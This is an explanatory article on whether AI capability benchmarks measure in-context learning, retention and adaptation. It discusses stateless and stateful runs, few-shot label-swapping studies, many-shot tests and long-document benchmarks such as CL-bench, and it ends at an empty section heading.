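# Whether AI capability benchmarks measure in-context learning and adaptation over long interactions

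## How capability benchmarks are run and what they reset

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers, researchers and buyers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to track how fast the models improve. In most widely used benchmarks, the tester gives the model a task, scores the response, and then starts the next task with nothing carried over from the previous one.

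A person who did a hundred related tasks in a row would probably get better at them, but a tester who wiped that person's memory after each task would never find out. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk by a Berkeley PhD student who co-wrote one of the newer benchmarks, compares the reset between benchmark tasks to restarting your life from scratch every time you do something. How these tests are run greatly affects how much they can reveal about a model's ability to learn from context and adapt as an interaction goes on.

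### From one question to one number

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is among the best-known exam-style benchmarks. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts and excludes questions that the leading models of the time could answer. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

One sample question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone in the tendon sheet of a tail muscle, which hummingbirds have but their relatives don't. The answer must be a number. The test software sends the question with a standing instruction to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and the model replies once. A second model, acting as judge, receives the question, the reply and the correct answer. It extracts the final answer from the reply and returns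 yes or no depending on whether it matches the correct one, giving no credit for the explanation. The tested model gets no feedback on whether it was right, and the software sends the next question, which may be about syllables in Biblical Hebrew, without any record of this one.

The benchmark score is the percentage of yes verdicts. In the original paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model scored 8.0%. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.2% for a much newer model, but with tools, which the original test did not allow for.

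That page lists the score beside those from thirteen other benchmarks. Such a set is a benchmark battery: several benchmarks whose scores appear together as a picture of what a model can do. Some organisations go on to boil the battery down to one figure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that a model-testing company computes from nine benchmarks, as a weighted average:

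index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Here each s is a model's score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's fixed weight. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions, has a weight of 10%, so one more correct answer adds 0.1 points to the HLE-Diamond score and 0.01 points to the index. The company first converts scores that use other scales. One of the nine benchmarks produces a chess-style rating, and the company subtracts 500 from it and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmarks differently in its Capabilities Index, and normally requires results on at least four of them before giving a model a general score.

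### What the model has to work with

The information a model uses to answer a question comes from either its weights or its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model learned from it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that developers freeze the weights when they release a model, so telling the model it did a good job does not change them. The context is the text the model is currently working from, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the most tokens the model can take in at once. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, roughly 25 novels.

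A turn is one message to the model and its reply. When a model works as an agent, meaning it uses tools to complete a task, a turn is usually one action, such as running a command, and its result.

The harness is the software that connects the model to the task and controls what the model sees, what information it keeps and what it can do. It can greatly affect performance. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models needed a complex harness to play Pokémon, while Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots. A benchmark score always measures a model together with its harness, even when it is listed under the model's name alone.

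Harnesses for long tasks often include compaction, which replaces a long interaction record with a shorter summary so that the model can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude itself writes the summary that replaces the older turns. OpenAI offers a version that starts when the token count crosses a threshold and produces an encrypted item that people cannot read. If an agent ignores something the user mentioned three hours earlier, it may be because the summary left it out. Testers can avoid this problem by turning compaction off. Artificial Analysis does so on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, so the agent always sees its full transcript.

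### Length and state

Discussions of benchmarks often run together two separate properties: how long each task is, and what survives from one task to the next.

In a single-turn test, the model gets one prompt and gives one reply, but the prompt can be anywhere from one sentence to many pages long. HLE-Diamond has short prompts. GDP.pdf, another benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index, has 100 tasks that draw on 4,592 pages of professional documents, about 46 pages per task. It is also a single-turn test, because the model receives all the text for a task in one message and answers without tools. A Terminal-Bench task, by contrast, can run to 500 steps.

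In a stateless run, the system starts each task with nothing from earlier tasks, while in a stateful run it keeps a record of them as text, notes or changed weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines a stateless system's behaviour as π(xₜ), where xₜ is the task at position t in a series. It defines a stateful system's behaviour as π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where Hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier tasks and the rewards they brought. A stateless system therefore cannot improve from one task to the next, and shuffling the tasks would not change its score, apart from random variation.

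Resetting between tasks gives every model the same starting point on each task and prevents an early mistake from affecting the rest of the run. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) grant that a reset keeps misleading experience from carrying over, but add that it may also force an agent to rediscover useful practices and repeat avoidable mistakes.

Even a benchmark that imitates continuous work can reset the model between tasks. AA-Briefcase, which carries 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, simulates business projects that last several weeks, with linked tasks and thousands of source files. But each task is an independent run, and the model does not get its own earlier submissions. When a later week builds on earlier work, every model may receive the same standard reference files instead of its own. This makes the comparison fair, but it also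 removes any benefit from having done the earlier weeks well.

Stateful benchmarks are newer. In one part of Continual Learning Bench, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names, with at most 15 exploratory queries per question. In the stateful condition, it keeps what it has learned from one question to the next. Continual AutoResearch, by Qin and colleagues, uses larger tasks. Each is a small machine-learning research project, normally with a 30-minute limit, and a series has three to five of them. In stateful runs the agent resumes the same session with its old conversation and files, while in stateless runs it gets a new session and an empty workspace.

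| | Stateless between tasks | Stateful between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each task is short | HLE-Diamond: one question, one answer | Continual Learning Bench, database task: 40 questions about one database |
| Each task is long | GDP.pdf: one prompt with long documents; Terminal-Bench 4.0: up to 500 steps | Continual AutoResearch: a series of 30-minute research projects |

Benchmark suites now use many more multi-turn tasks than they once did. Agent tasks with many turns make up 60% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. But all nine benchmarks still run each task separately.

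The term "stateful" can be misleading. A table in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench as having a "stateful environment", meaning one that the agent can change, such as a file system or a database. Here the term does not refer to memory of earlier tasks, and the same table lists Terminal-Bench as lacking reuse of experience between levels of a task series.

A stateful run also doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. Asawa gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition. A model can work through the problems in sequence with its memory on, but their authors designed them independently, so solving the third may not help with the fourth. The same is true of the questions about hummingbird tendons and Hebrew syllables.

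### An employee's first week

Words like learning, memory and adaptability cover several things that a test could pick up separately. Suppose a company hires a bookkeeper.

On Monday a colleague shows her three invoices with the correct account codes written on them. She works out the pattern and codes the fourth herself. The counterpart in a model is in-context learning: getting better at a task because of what is in the input, with the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the first demonstration in 2020, according to Transformer, and adding worked examples to a prompt for this purpose goes by the name of few-shot prompting. (The parallel with the bookkeeper is loose in one respect. Something lasting changes in her brain, whereas a model loses the improvement as soon as the harness clears the context.)

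Suppose a manager tells a bookkeeper on Monday that one supplier wants payment in euros, and on Thursday the bookkeeper pays it in euros. This shows retention, which means correctly using something said earlier in the interaction. Learning requires retention, but a bookkeeper could follow every instruction from Monday and be no faster or more accurate by Friday. Qin and colleagues similarly concluded that, for research agents, retaining experience and using it effectively are distinct capabilities.

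On Wednesday the company switches accounting software and the old codes stop working. She notices the rejected entries and starts using the new codes. Adaptation means changing behaviour to suit new or newly discovered conditions. It can conflict with retention, because she now has to drop the old codes while still remembering the euros. Similarly, halfway through the database task in Continual Learning Bench, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so part of what the agent has found out is no longer true.

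A second, equally able recruit might have asked a colleague whenever in doubt, where the first recruit experimented, or kept entering the old codes long after the software began rejecting them. Learning dispositions are lasting tendencies of this kind in how a system learns, such as how much it explores or how readily it drops a refuted belief. They describe what a system tends to do, which can fall well short of what it is able to do.

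Some writers would not call much of this learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and compares a chatbot with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Asawa holds that a system can carry learning forward in its context, an external store of notes or its weights. The broader usage suits a discussion of tests because a tester can observe whether earlier experience improves later work without knowing where the improvement is stored.

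### Measuring an ability and merely tracking it

Suppose the company had chosen its bookkeeper by written exam. High marks might well predict who would settle into the job fastest, but the exam wouldn't measure that ability, because nobody settles into a job while taking an exam. This matters when something disrupts the correlation. For example, if applicants hire tutors to drill them on past papers, their marks go up but they settle in no faster.

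Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A fault in any of these can undermine the claims people base on the score.

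Such faults are common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers benchmarks only up to 2024, before most of today's agent benchmarks appeared, so it may not describe those well.

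*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic criteria for checking whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should be distinguishable from the results of tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second criterion could be harder for a test of learning to meet. If a single general factor drives most benchmark scores, a test of learning may rank models much as a test of knowledge does, and the ranking alone will not show which ability the test measures.

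A more direct check is to imagine two models that differ in only one ability and ask whether their scores would differ. On the hummingbird question, neither in-context learning nor retention would make much difference, because the prompt contains no lesson and no earlier remark. On GDP.pdf, a model that learns more from the documents should score higher, but adaptation would matter little because nothing changes after the prompt arrives. On Terminal-Bench, all four abilities could matter. When a command fails and the error message reveals something unexpected about the machine, an agent that explores further, remembers what it found and changes its plan is more likely to pass. Another agent may get the same score because it knew the solution from training.

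None of the benchmarks in the left-hand column of the table measures learning between tasks. Because of the reset, nothing a system could have learned from the first 65 Terminal-Bench tasks affects the 66th. Measuring that learning requires a second run in which the system keeps its state between tasks, and comparing the two runs gives the system's gain. Two questions remain open for an ordinary battery. The first is how much of a score on a long task comes from learning during the task and how much from knowledge the model already had. The second is whether the score could still predict learning between tasks, even though that learning cannot change it.

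## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

An example in a prompt is an input paired with the right output, such as an invoice with its account code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one example, and a few-shot prompt added as many as the context window could hold, typically 10 to 100. As context windows grew, researchers began to include hundreds of examples, sometimes more than a thousand, and called this many-shot in-context learning. According to *AdapShot* (2026), the first systematic study of many-shot learning appeared in 2024 and found substantial gains.

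A model can do well on a few-shot test without learning much from the examples, because it may have already learned the task during training. Much of the research on few-shot learning is about telling these two cases apart.

### How much the context helps

One early measure needs no examples at all. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the loss on an early token with the loss on a late one:

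learning score = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

L₅₀ is the average loss on the 50th token of a text, taken over many texts, and L₅₀₀ is the same for the 500th token. Suppose a model gives the right 50th token a probability of 10% and the right 500th token a probability of 15%. The losses are 2.30 and 1.90, so the score is 0.40. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The paper sometimes subtracts the other way round, which makes the score negative.)

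The score jumped early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. It was also about 0.4 for models of nearly every size, although the GPT-3 paper had found that few-shot learning improves dramatically with size. Olsson and colleagues point to a flaw in the measure that may explain this. A better model already has a lower loss at the 50th token, and taking another 0.4 off a low loss is probably harder than taking it off a high one. The score is therefore a poor way to compare models, and equal scores don't show that large models learn no more from context than small ones.

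The score also counts everything that makes late tokens easier to predict, including repeated names. Completing a repeated name is closer to retention than to learning a task. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model was better after the jump at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then.

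In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that a task involves some kind of in-context learning whenever an ideal predictor does better with the earlier context than without it. Under this definition, few-shot learning is one narrow case, alongside following instructions, continuing a time series, working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, and playing a role. As an example of role-playing, they cite a prompt that contained no examples, only a statement that a masterful French translator was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. It worked better than simple few-shot prompts. Even repeating a piece of information after a delay counts as a minimal case. This broad definition is useful for studying where the ability comes from, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can learn an unfamiliar task needs a narrower one.

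### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Suppose a model is given prompts that each contain some film reviews, labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to label, and it labels 90% of the new reviews correctly. It may have learned how to label reviews from the examples, which would be task learning. But its training data included many reviews, so the examples may only have indicated which familiar task to do, which would be task recognition.

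Researchers separate the two by changing the labels in the examples. The table shows what two imaginary models would score if both get 90% with correct labels. The tester marks answers against each review's true sentiment in every row except the last, where "foo" is correct for a negative review and "bar" for a positive one.

| Labels in the examples | Model that only recognises the task | Model that learns the labelling from the examples |
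|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | about 50% |
| Swapped | 90% | 10% |
| "Foo" and "bar" | about 50% | 90% |

Correct labels can't tell the two models apart, and most few-shot tests use correct labels. With swapped labels, a lower score means more learning.

The first large experiment of this kind suggested that models were recognizing the task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The examples still helped, mainly by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer.

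Unlike random labels, swapped labels contain a rule that a model can learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used 16 examples per label and found that swapping the labels cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, well below the level of guessing. The smallest models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. The larger models seemed able to learn a labelling that contradicted their training, while the smaller ones seemed mostly to recognise familiar tasks.

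Those models are now years out of date, and later work has made it less clear that this kind of learning depends on size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion weights could learn swapped labels on some tasks. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight swapped ones, which matches neither column of the table. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels. But Wei and colleagues used four times as many examples for two labels, and Krishna Kumar's prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, so a model that ignored the swapped labels was following that instruction.

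Labels can matter a great deal even in small models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six models with at most 8 billion weights to classify short descriptions as "dog" or "cat" after eight examples. With a balanced mix of labels, they got between 51% and 86% of the dog descriptions right, but when all eight examples were labeled "cat", they got at most 12%. This may not be a mistake, since a person might also conclude from eight "cat" labels in a row that the answer is always "cat". But when the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models Liu tested gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and the nonsense words a combined probability of 42% to 67%. This suggests that random labels did so little damage in 2022 because they still included both real answers.

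A single model can do both task recognition and task learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced them to different attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Disabling one set of heads made task recognition collapse, while disabling the other mainly reduced accuracy. A few-shot score usually reflects both abilities, in proportions that vary with the task.

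### Examples in benchmark batteries

Standard test batteries that use few-shot prompts give each model a fixed number of correctly labelled examples and report its score. Testers also need the zero-shot score, measured without examples, to see how much the examples contributed. That contribution can vary widely between tasks, as Krishna Kumar's figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show. On film reviews, the model scored 90.4% with no examples and 92.5% with eight, so the examples added little. On judging whether two questions mean the same thing, its score rose from 40.6% to 78.4%, but the examples could have raised it just by clarifying what the task was.

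*Learning how to Forget* (2026) observes that in most of its benchmark tasks the examples serve only as formatting guides. It contrasts these with three classification datasets that label categories with numbers, so a model can learn what each number means only from the examples. A high score on those datasets is much better evidence of learning, although a model may achieve it by copying the label of the most similar example.

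Many benchmark batteries now leave examples out of the prompt. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, sends each question with only a standing instruction. This is probably partly because models now have less need for examples. Early language models had learned only to continue text, so they needed to see what an answer should look like. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* that few-shot prompting met this need fairly well before instruction-tuned models became available. Instruction tuning further trains a model to do what users ask, and a tuned model can often get the format from one sentence.

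Examples can also lower accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when examples retrieved from the training data replaced random ones. These figures come from a subset of settings in which prompts with examples were already doing worse than prompts without them, so they don't show the usual effect. The paper attributes the drop to distraction by the examples and the length of the prompt. A tester who wants to measure a model's best performance may reasonably avoid both.

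But a zero-shot test can also underestimate a model. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that conflicted with what they had learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs were visible, models often answered two. Adding 16 similar pictures with the right answers to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model tested, by 27.2 points on the altered pictures, but changed it by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones.

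The models could evidently already count legs, and the examples got them to do so instead of relying on what they knew about peacocks. Examples helped much less where the underlying visual ability was weak or missing. All five model families tested at around 30 billion weights improved overall, by 9.7 to 30.3 points. So examples can greatly improve recent models' performance without teaching them a new skill, and a test battery with no examples would have recorded the existing skill as missing.

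### Tasks with unfamiliar symbols

Recognition should be less of a problem if a task is unlike anything in a model's training. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, De Wynter (2026) tried to approximate this with nine tasks built from artificial strings and symbols. In one, the model has to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. In others, it has to check a route through a maze, decide whether one string is the reverse of another, or work out the balance on a vending machine. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 or 2024, with between 0 and 100 examples. The main results are based on 1.89 million predictions per model.

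More examples generally helped, and average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than a typical few-shot prompt contains. Even when random words replaced the instructions, accuracy rose with the number of examples until it roughly matched accuracy with normal prompts. The models must have been getting a good deal of information from the examples.

Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. On one maze task, prompts with two examples and no instructions gave an average accuracy of 9%, and prompts with 100 examples gave 77%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the task was yes-or-no. At 9%, most answers must have been in the wrong format, which the study counted as incorrect. The rise from 9% to 50% could come from learning how to answer, and only the rise above 50% requires any understanding of mazes.

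Results differed widely even between related tasks. The best average was 94% for spotting a particular pattern in a string, close to the 95% ceiling that de Wynter created by deliberately mislabelling 5% of the data. It was 63% for checking whether a path led all the way through a maze, and 16% for calculating the vending-machine balance, where extra examples barely helped. Simple machine-learning methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance on about half of the tasks, though the best model and prompt beat those methods on nearly all the tasks where de Wynter compared them.

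De Wynter also ran each task on five test sets, one drawn from the same distribution as the examples and four that differed from it by increasing amounts, for instance in the size of the maze. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, and the fall was more than three times as steep for chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its reasoning first, as for prompts that contained only examples. Chain-of-thought prompting was the most successful method, with the best results on four of the nine tasks, but it was also among the most sensitive to changes in the test data.

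The paper concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one. This depends on a demanding definition. A system f has learned a task if, for every test set E,

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε and δ are small tolerances and E may come from a different distribution than the examples did. Textbook versions usually require success only on new data from the same distribution. By that easier standard, the models came close to learning some of the tasks. The stricter one is arguably more relevant to a user whose next invoice may not look like the last hundred.

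De Wynter left out models that reason at length before answering, and predicted that they would score higher but still be fragile. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested leading reasoning models on a different task and report that even the best could not reliably use new patterns given in the prompt. The open-weight models they examined often held the new information in their internal states but struggled to act on it.

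### Hundreds of examples

Early many-shot tests gave mixed results on whether models learn better from hundreds of examples than from ten, partly because the tests measured different things.

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder by increasing the number of possible labels. Its six datasets have between 28 and 174 labels, and the prompts contain up to five examples of each. On a dataset of bank customers' requests with 77 labels, most of the 15 models benefited from extra examples, at least up to a point. On the hardest dataset, where the model chooses which of 174 words or phrases connects two sentences, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14% and every other model scored close to zero. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 87% after training on the task. The comparison is a little unfair, since the dataset has at least 10,000 training examples of each label and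 the prompts contained at most five.

*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of many-shot task. In the first, a model can do well by finding the few examples most like the new case. In the second, it has to take in all the examples, as when they jointly define a rule. Every model tested kept improving on the first kind up to a context of 16,000 tokens, but many struggled on the second with as few as 2,000. A rising score on the first kind may owe more to retrieval than to learning a general rule.

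Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (NeurIPS) that language models learn well from a few examples but not from many. They put solved mathematics problems into the prompt. Four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, improved at first, then got worse as the number of examples grew. Two Qwen2.5 models designed for contexts of a million tokens declined later, with accuracy falling sharply beyond about 900 examples. But three examples in the prompt helped as much as training on 5,000.

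This is thin support for a claim about language models in general, because the largest model in the many-shot test had only 14 billion weights. Mathematics is also an odd choice for measuring learning, since the models already knew a lot of it. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that problems given without solutions can also improve performance, perhaps by prompting the model to use relevant skills it already has. If so, three examples may be enough to do that, and adding 900 more may do little except lengthen the prompt.

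*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could learn tasks by imitation. Each prompt contained up to 512 complete records of an expert doing one of six tasks, such as playing chess or tic-tac-toe, moving through a grid or solving a crossword, but did not explain the rules. The researchers plotted scores against the number of records, and most of these learning curves were flat. At chess, the models almost always lost to a deliberately weakened program, however many expert games the prompt contained.

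A flat curve can have several causes. OpenAI's o1 was already near-perfect on some versions of the grid task, so it had little room to improve. A solved crossword gives little help with the clues of another one. Some curves did rise. o1-mini and o1-preview reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 records, and Gemini models got steadily better at the grid task when the prompt gave positions as coordinates. When the prompt drew the same grid in text characters, most models got worse with more records. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a check in which the model faced the same episode it had just seen and only had to copy the expert's moves. Every model except o1-mini did well, so most of them could find and reuse what was in the prompt but had difficulty applying it to a new position.

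The models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's are much more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models would achieve. Prompt length is still a concern, however. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, from November 2026, found that adding material to prompts improved performance at first but eventually pushed it below that of a prompt with no examples. A many-shot score therefore measures at least two abilities, learning from the examples and coping with a long input, and a model that copes badly with long inputs may look as if it is bad at learning from examples. Tests of learning from long documents have the same problem.

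### Following examples and following instructions

Lampinen and colleagues count both few-shot learning and instruction following as in-context learning, which raises the question of whether one score could stand for both. İrsoy and colleagues, in work presented at the EMNLP conference, tested 18 open-weight models that exist in two versions, before and after instruction tuning. They blended the two sets of weights:

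W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_instruct − W_base)

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully tuned one. The researchers tried values in steps of one eighth and measured few-shot performance on 21 language tasks. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of an older GPT-4 model.

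For all 18 models, few-shot scores were highest somewhere below full tuning, usually a few points above the fully tuned model's score. The same blends were generally worse at following instructions. The best blend of Llama-3 8B raised the few-shot average from the fully tuned model's 58.3 to 61.9, but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 15.8 points. For Llama-3.3 70B, the few-shot average rose by 1.4 points and the win rate fell by only 0.9. For many of the larger models, slightly less tuning improved few-shot scores with almost no loss in instruction following.

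A gain on one measure can therefore come with a loss on the other, so neither can safely be used alone to judge both. It is less clear whether instruction tuning weakened the models' ability to learn from examples. Few-shot scores also depend on what the models already knew, which tuning may have partly erased, and tuned models tend to give chatty answers that are harder to mark automatically.

Altering the labels in the examples tests in-context learning more directly. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with instruction-tuned versions of them. With the nonsense labels "foo" and "bar", tuning improved the smallest model's accuracy by 9.6 points, which suggests that it had become better at learning from examples. With swapped labels, an untuned PaLM model followed the examples often enough that its accuracy fell to 31%, while the tuned models never fell below chance. A tester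 who used only swapped labels would therefore conclude that instruction tuning had made in-context learning worse, the opposite of what the nonsense labels suggest.

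## Learning new material from a long document

People often learn new work from a manual rather than from worked examples, and a tester can put a manual in a model's prompt. Questions about a long document can measure the ability to find a fact in it or the ability to learn a system of rules from it well enough to apply them.

Suppose an imaginary ferry company has a 100-page rulebook, and the prompt contains all of it. One question is what it costs to take a bicycle. A sentence on page 63 gives the price as 4 crowns, so the model only has to find that sentence and repeat the number. Another question is about an islander who missed Friday's boat and wants to take Sunday's instead, this time with a bicycle. How much more does she have to pay? Six rules from different parts of the book matter here:

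- An adult ticket costs 20 crowns.
- Islanders pay half price.
- Passenger fares are 50% higher at weekends.
- Islanders get no discount at weekends.
- The price of a missed ticket counts towards a new one within three days.
- A bicycle costs 4 crowns.

Her Friday ticket cost 10 crowns and the Sunday fare is 30, so she owes 20 crowns for herself and 4 for the bicycle, 24 in all. No sentence in the rulebook contains that answer, and nothing in the question points to the rule about weekend discounts.

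Both questions involve in-context learning under Lampinen and colleagues' broad definition, because the rulebook helps with both. But a model that can answer only the bicycle question has shown little more than retention. A correct answer to the missed-boat question is much better evidence of learning, although a model that has learned the rules could still get it wrong through bad arithmetic.

### Finding facts in long texts

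The simplest long-context test is usually called "needle in a haystack". The tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that the sentence answers. RULER, a benchmark from 2024, has 13 tasks, which include plain retrieval but also tracing a chain of references and combining information from several places.

In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia describe a Stanford leaderboard that compares ten models from five organisations on five tasks from existing benchmarks. Two of the tasks come from RULER, whose software takes a question and the short passages needed to answer it, then adds irrelevant passages until the input is about 128,000 tokens long. One of these tasks requires only a single passage, while the other requires the model to connect several. Two more tasks use whole novels. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the plot, and in the other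 it writes a summary. The test's developers replaced the main characters' names to make it harder for a model to rely on having seen the book in training.

The fifth task, MRCR, is a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the second tapir poem, and put a given random string of characters in front of it. The score depends on how closely the model's reply matches the original, and is zero if the string is missing. This is a demanding test of retention, but a model could get full marks without learning anything about the subjects in the conversation.

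A low score on tests like these is informative, because a model can't apply a rule that it can't find. Mai and Attia note that earlier long-context models failed even simple hidden-fact tests. A high score is weaker evidence, because the model can often use the question's wording to find the right passage and copy the answer. The RULER passages also come from datasets that have been public since 2018, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. The tasks about novels require a wider grasp of the text, but they still mostly concern what is in the book rather than what would follow from it in a new case. Ruoss and colleagues found a similar gap in games between copying an expert's moves and applying them to a new position.

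### Tencent's CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench, a benchmark whose questions are closer to the one about the missed boat. It has 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The average input is 10,400 tokens long and the longest is 65,000, about the length of the ferry rulebook. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

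| Material | Example | Tasks | Average score of ten models | GPT-5.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The laws and court cases of a fictional country | 663 | 18% | 25% |
| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 566 | 17% | 24% |
| Procedures | The manual for a drone delivery system | 471 | 19% | 24% |
| Data and simulations | Measurements of an electron in a magnetic field | 199 | 12% | 18% |

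The experts used three methods to keep the necessary knowledge out of the models' training data. They invented material, altered real material (such as by changing a historical event or a mathematical definition), or chose material that was very specialised or very recent. Altered material is similar to the swapped labels in few-shot tests, since a model that relies on its training will get the answer wrong. Recent material offers weaker protection, because a product manual that was new in 2025 could easily be in a later model's training data.

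As a control, Dou and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best model at launch, 1,000 of the tasks without the documents. It solved 0.9% of them, compared with 23.7% of the full set when it had the documents. Few long-document tests have such clear evidence that models need the document.

Epoch AI says in its guide to the benchmark, *CL-bench*, that the test measures learning from context rather than recall of memorised facts. The control run supports the claim that the test doesn't measure recall. But it can't separate learning from retrieval from the context, because removing the rulebook would make the bicycle question just as impossible as the missed-boat question. Distinguishing the two requires looking at what the tasks involve.

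Each task has a rubric, a list of yes-or-no requirements that the answer must meet. There are 31,607 requirements, or about 17 per task. Some only require retrieval, such as one quoted by Dou and colleagues that the answer give the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as stated in one of the sources. Others require the model to apply what it has read. In the drone task, a user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the mandatory request for airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

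### Scores and errors at launch

The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. Reasoning for longer raised GPT-5.1's score only a little, from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7%. Models did worst on tasks where they had to work out a law from data instead of applying one that the document stated.

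Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could have several. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored something in the context, 60% to 66% misused it, and 33% to 46% broke a formatting instruction. On the missed-boat question, overlooking the rule about weekend discounts would count as ignoring the context, and adding the weekend surcharge to the bicycle would count as misusing it. Better models tended to ignore less, but they misused the context about as often as the others. This suggests that models also had trouble applying the relevant material once they had found it.

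Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of tasks with contexts of more than 32,000. As with many-shot prompts, a general difficulty with long inputs may explain part of the drop.

### One missed requirement

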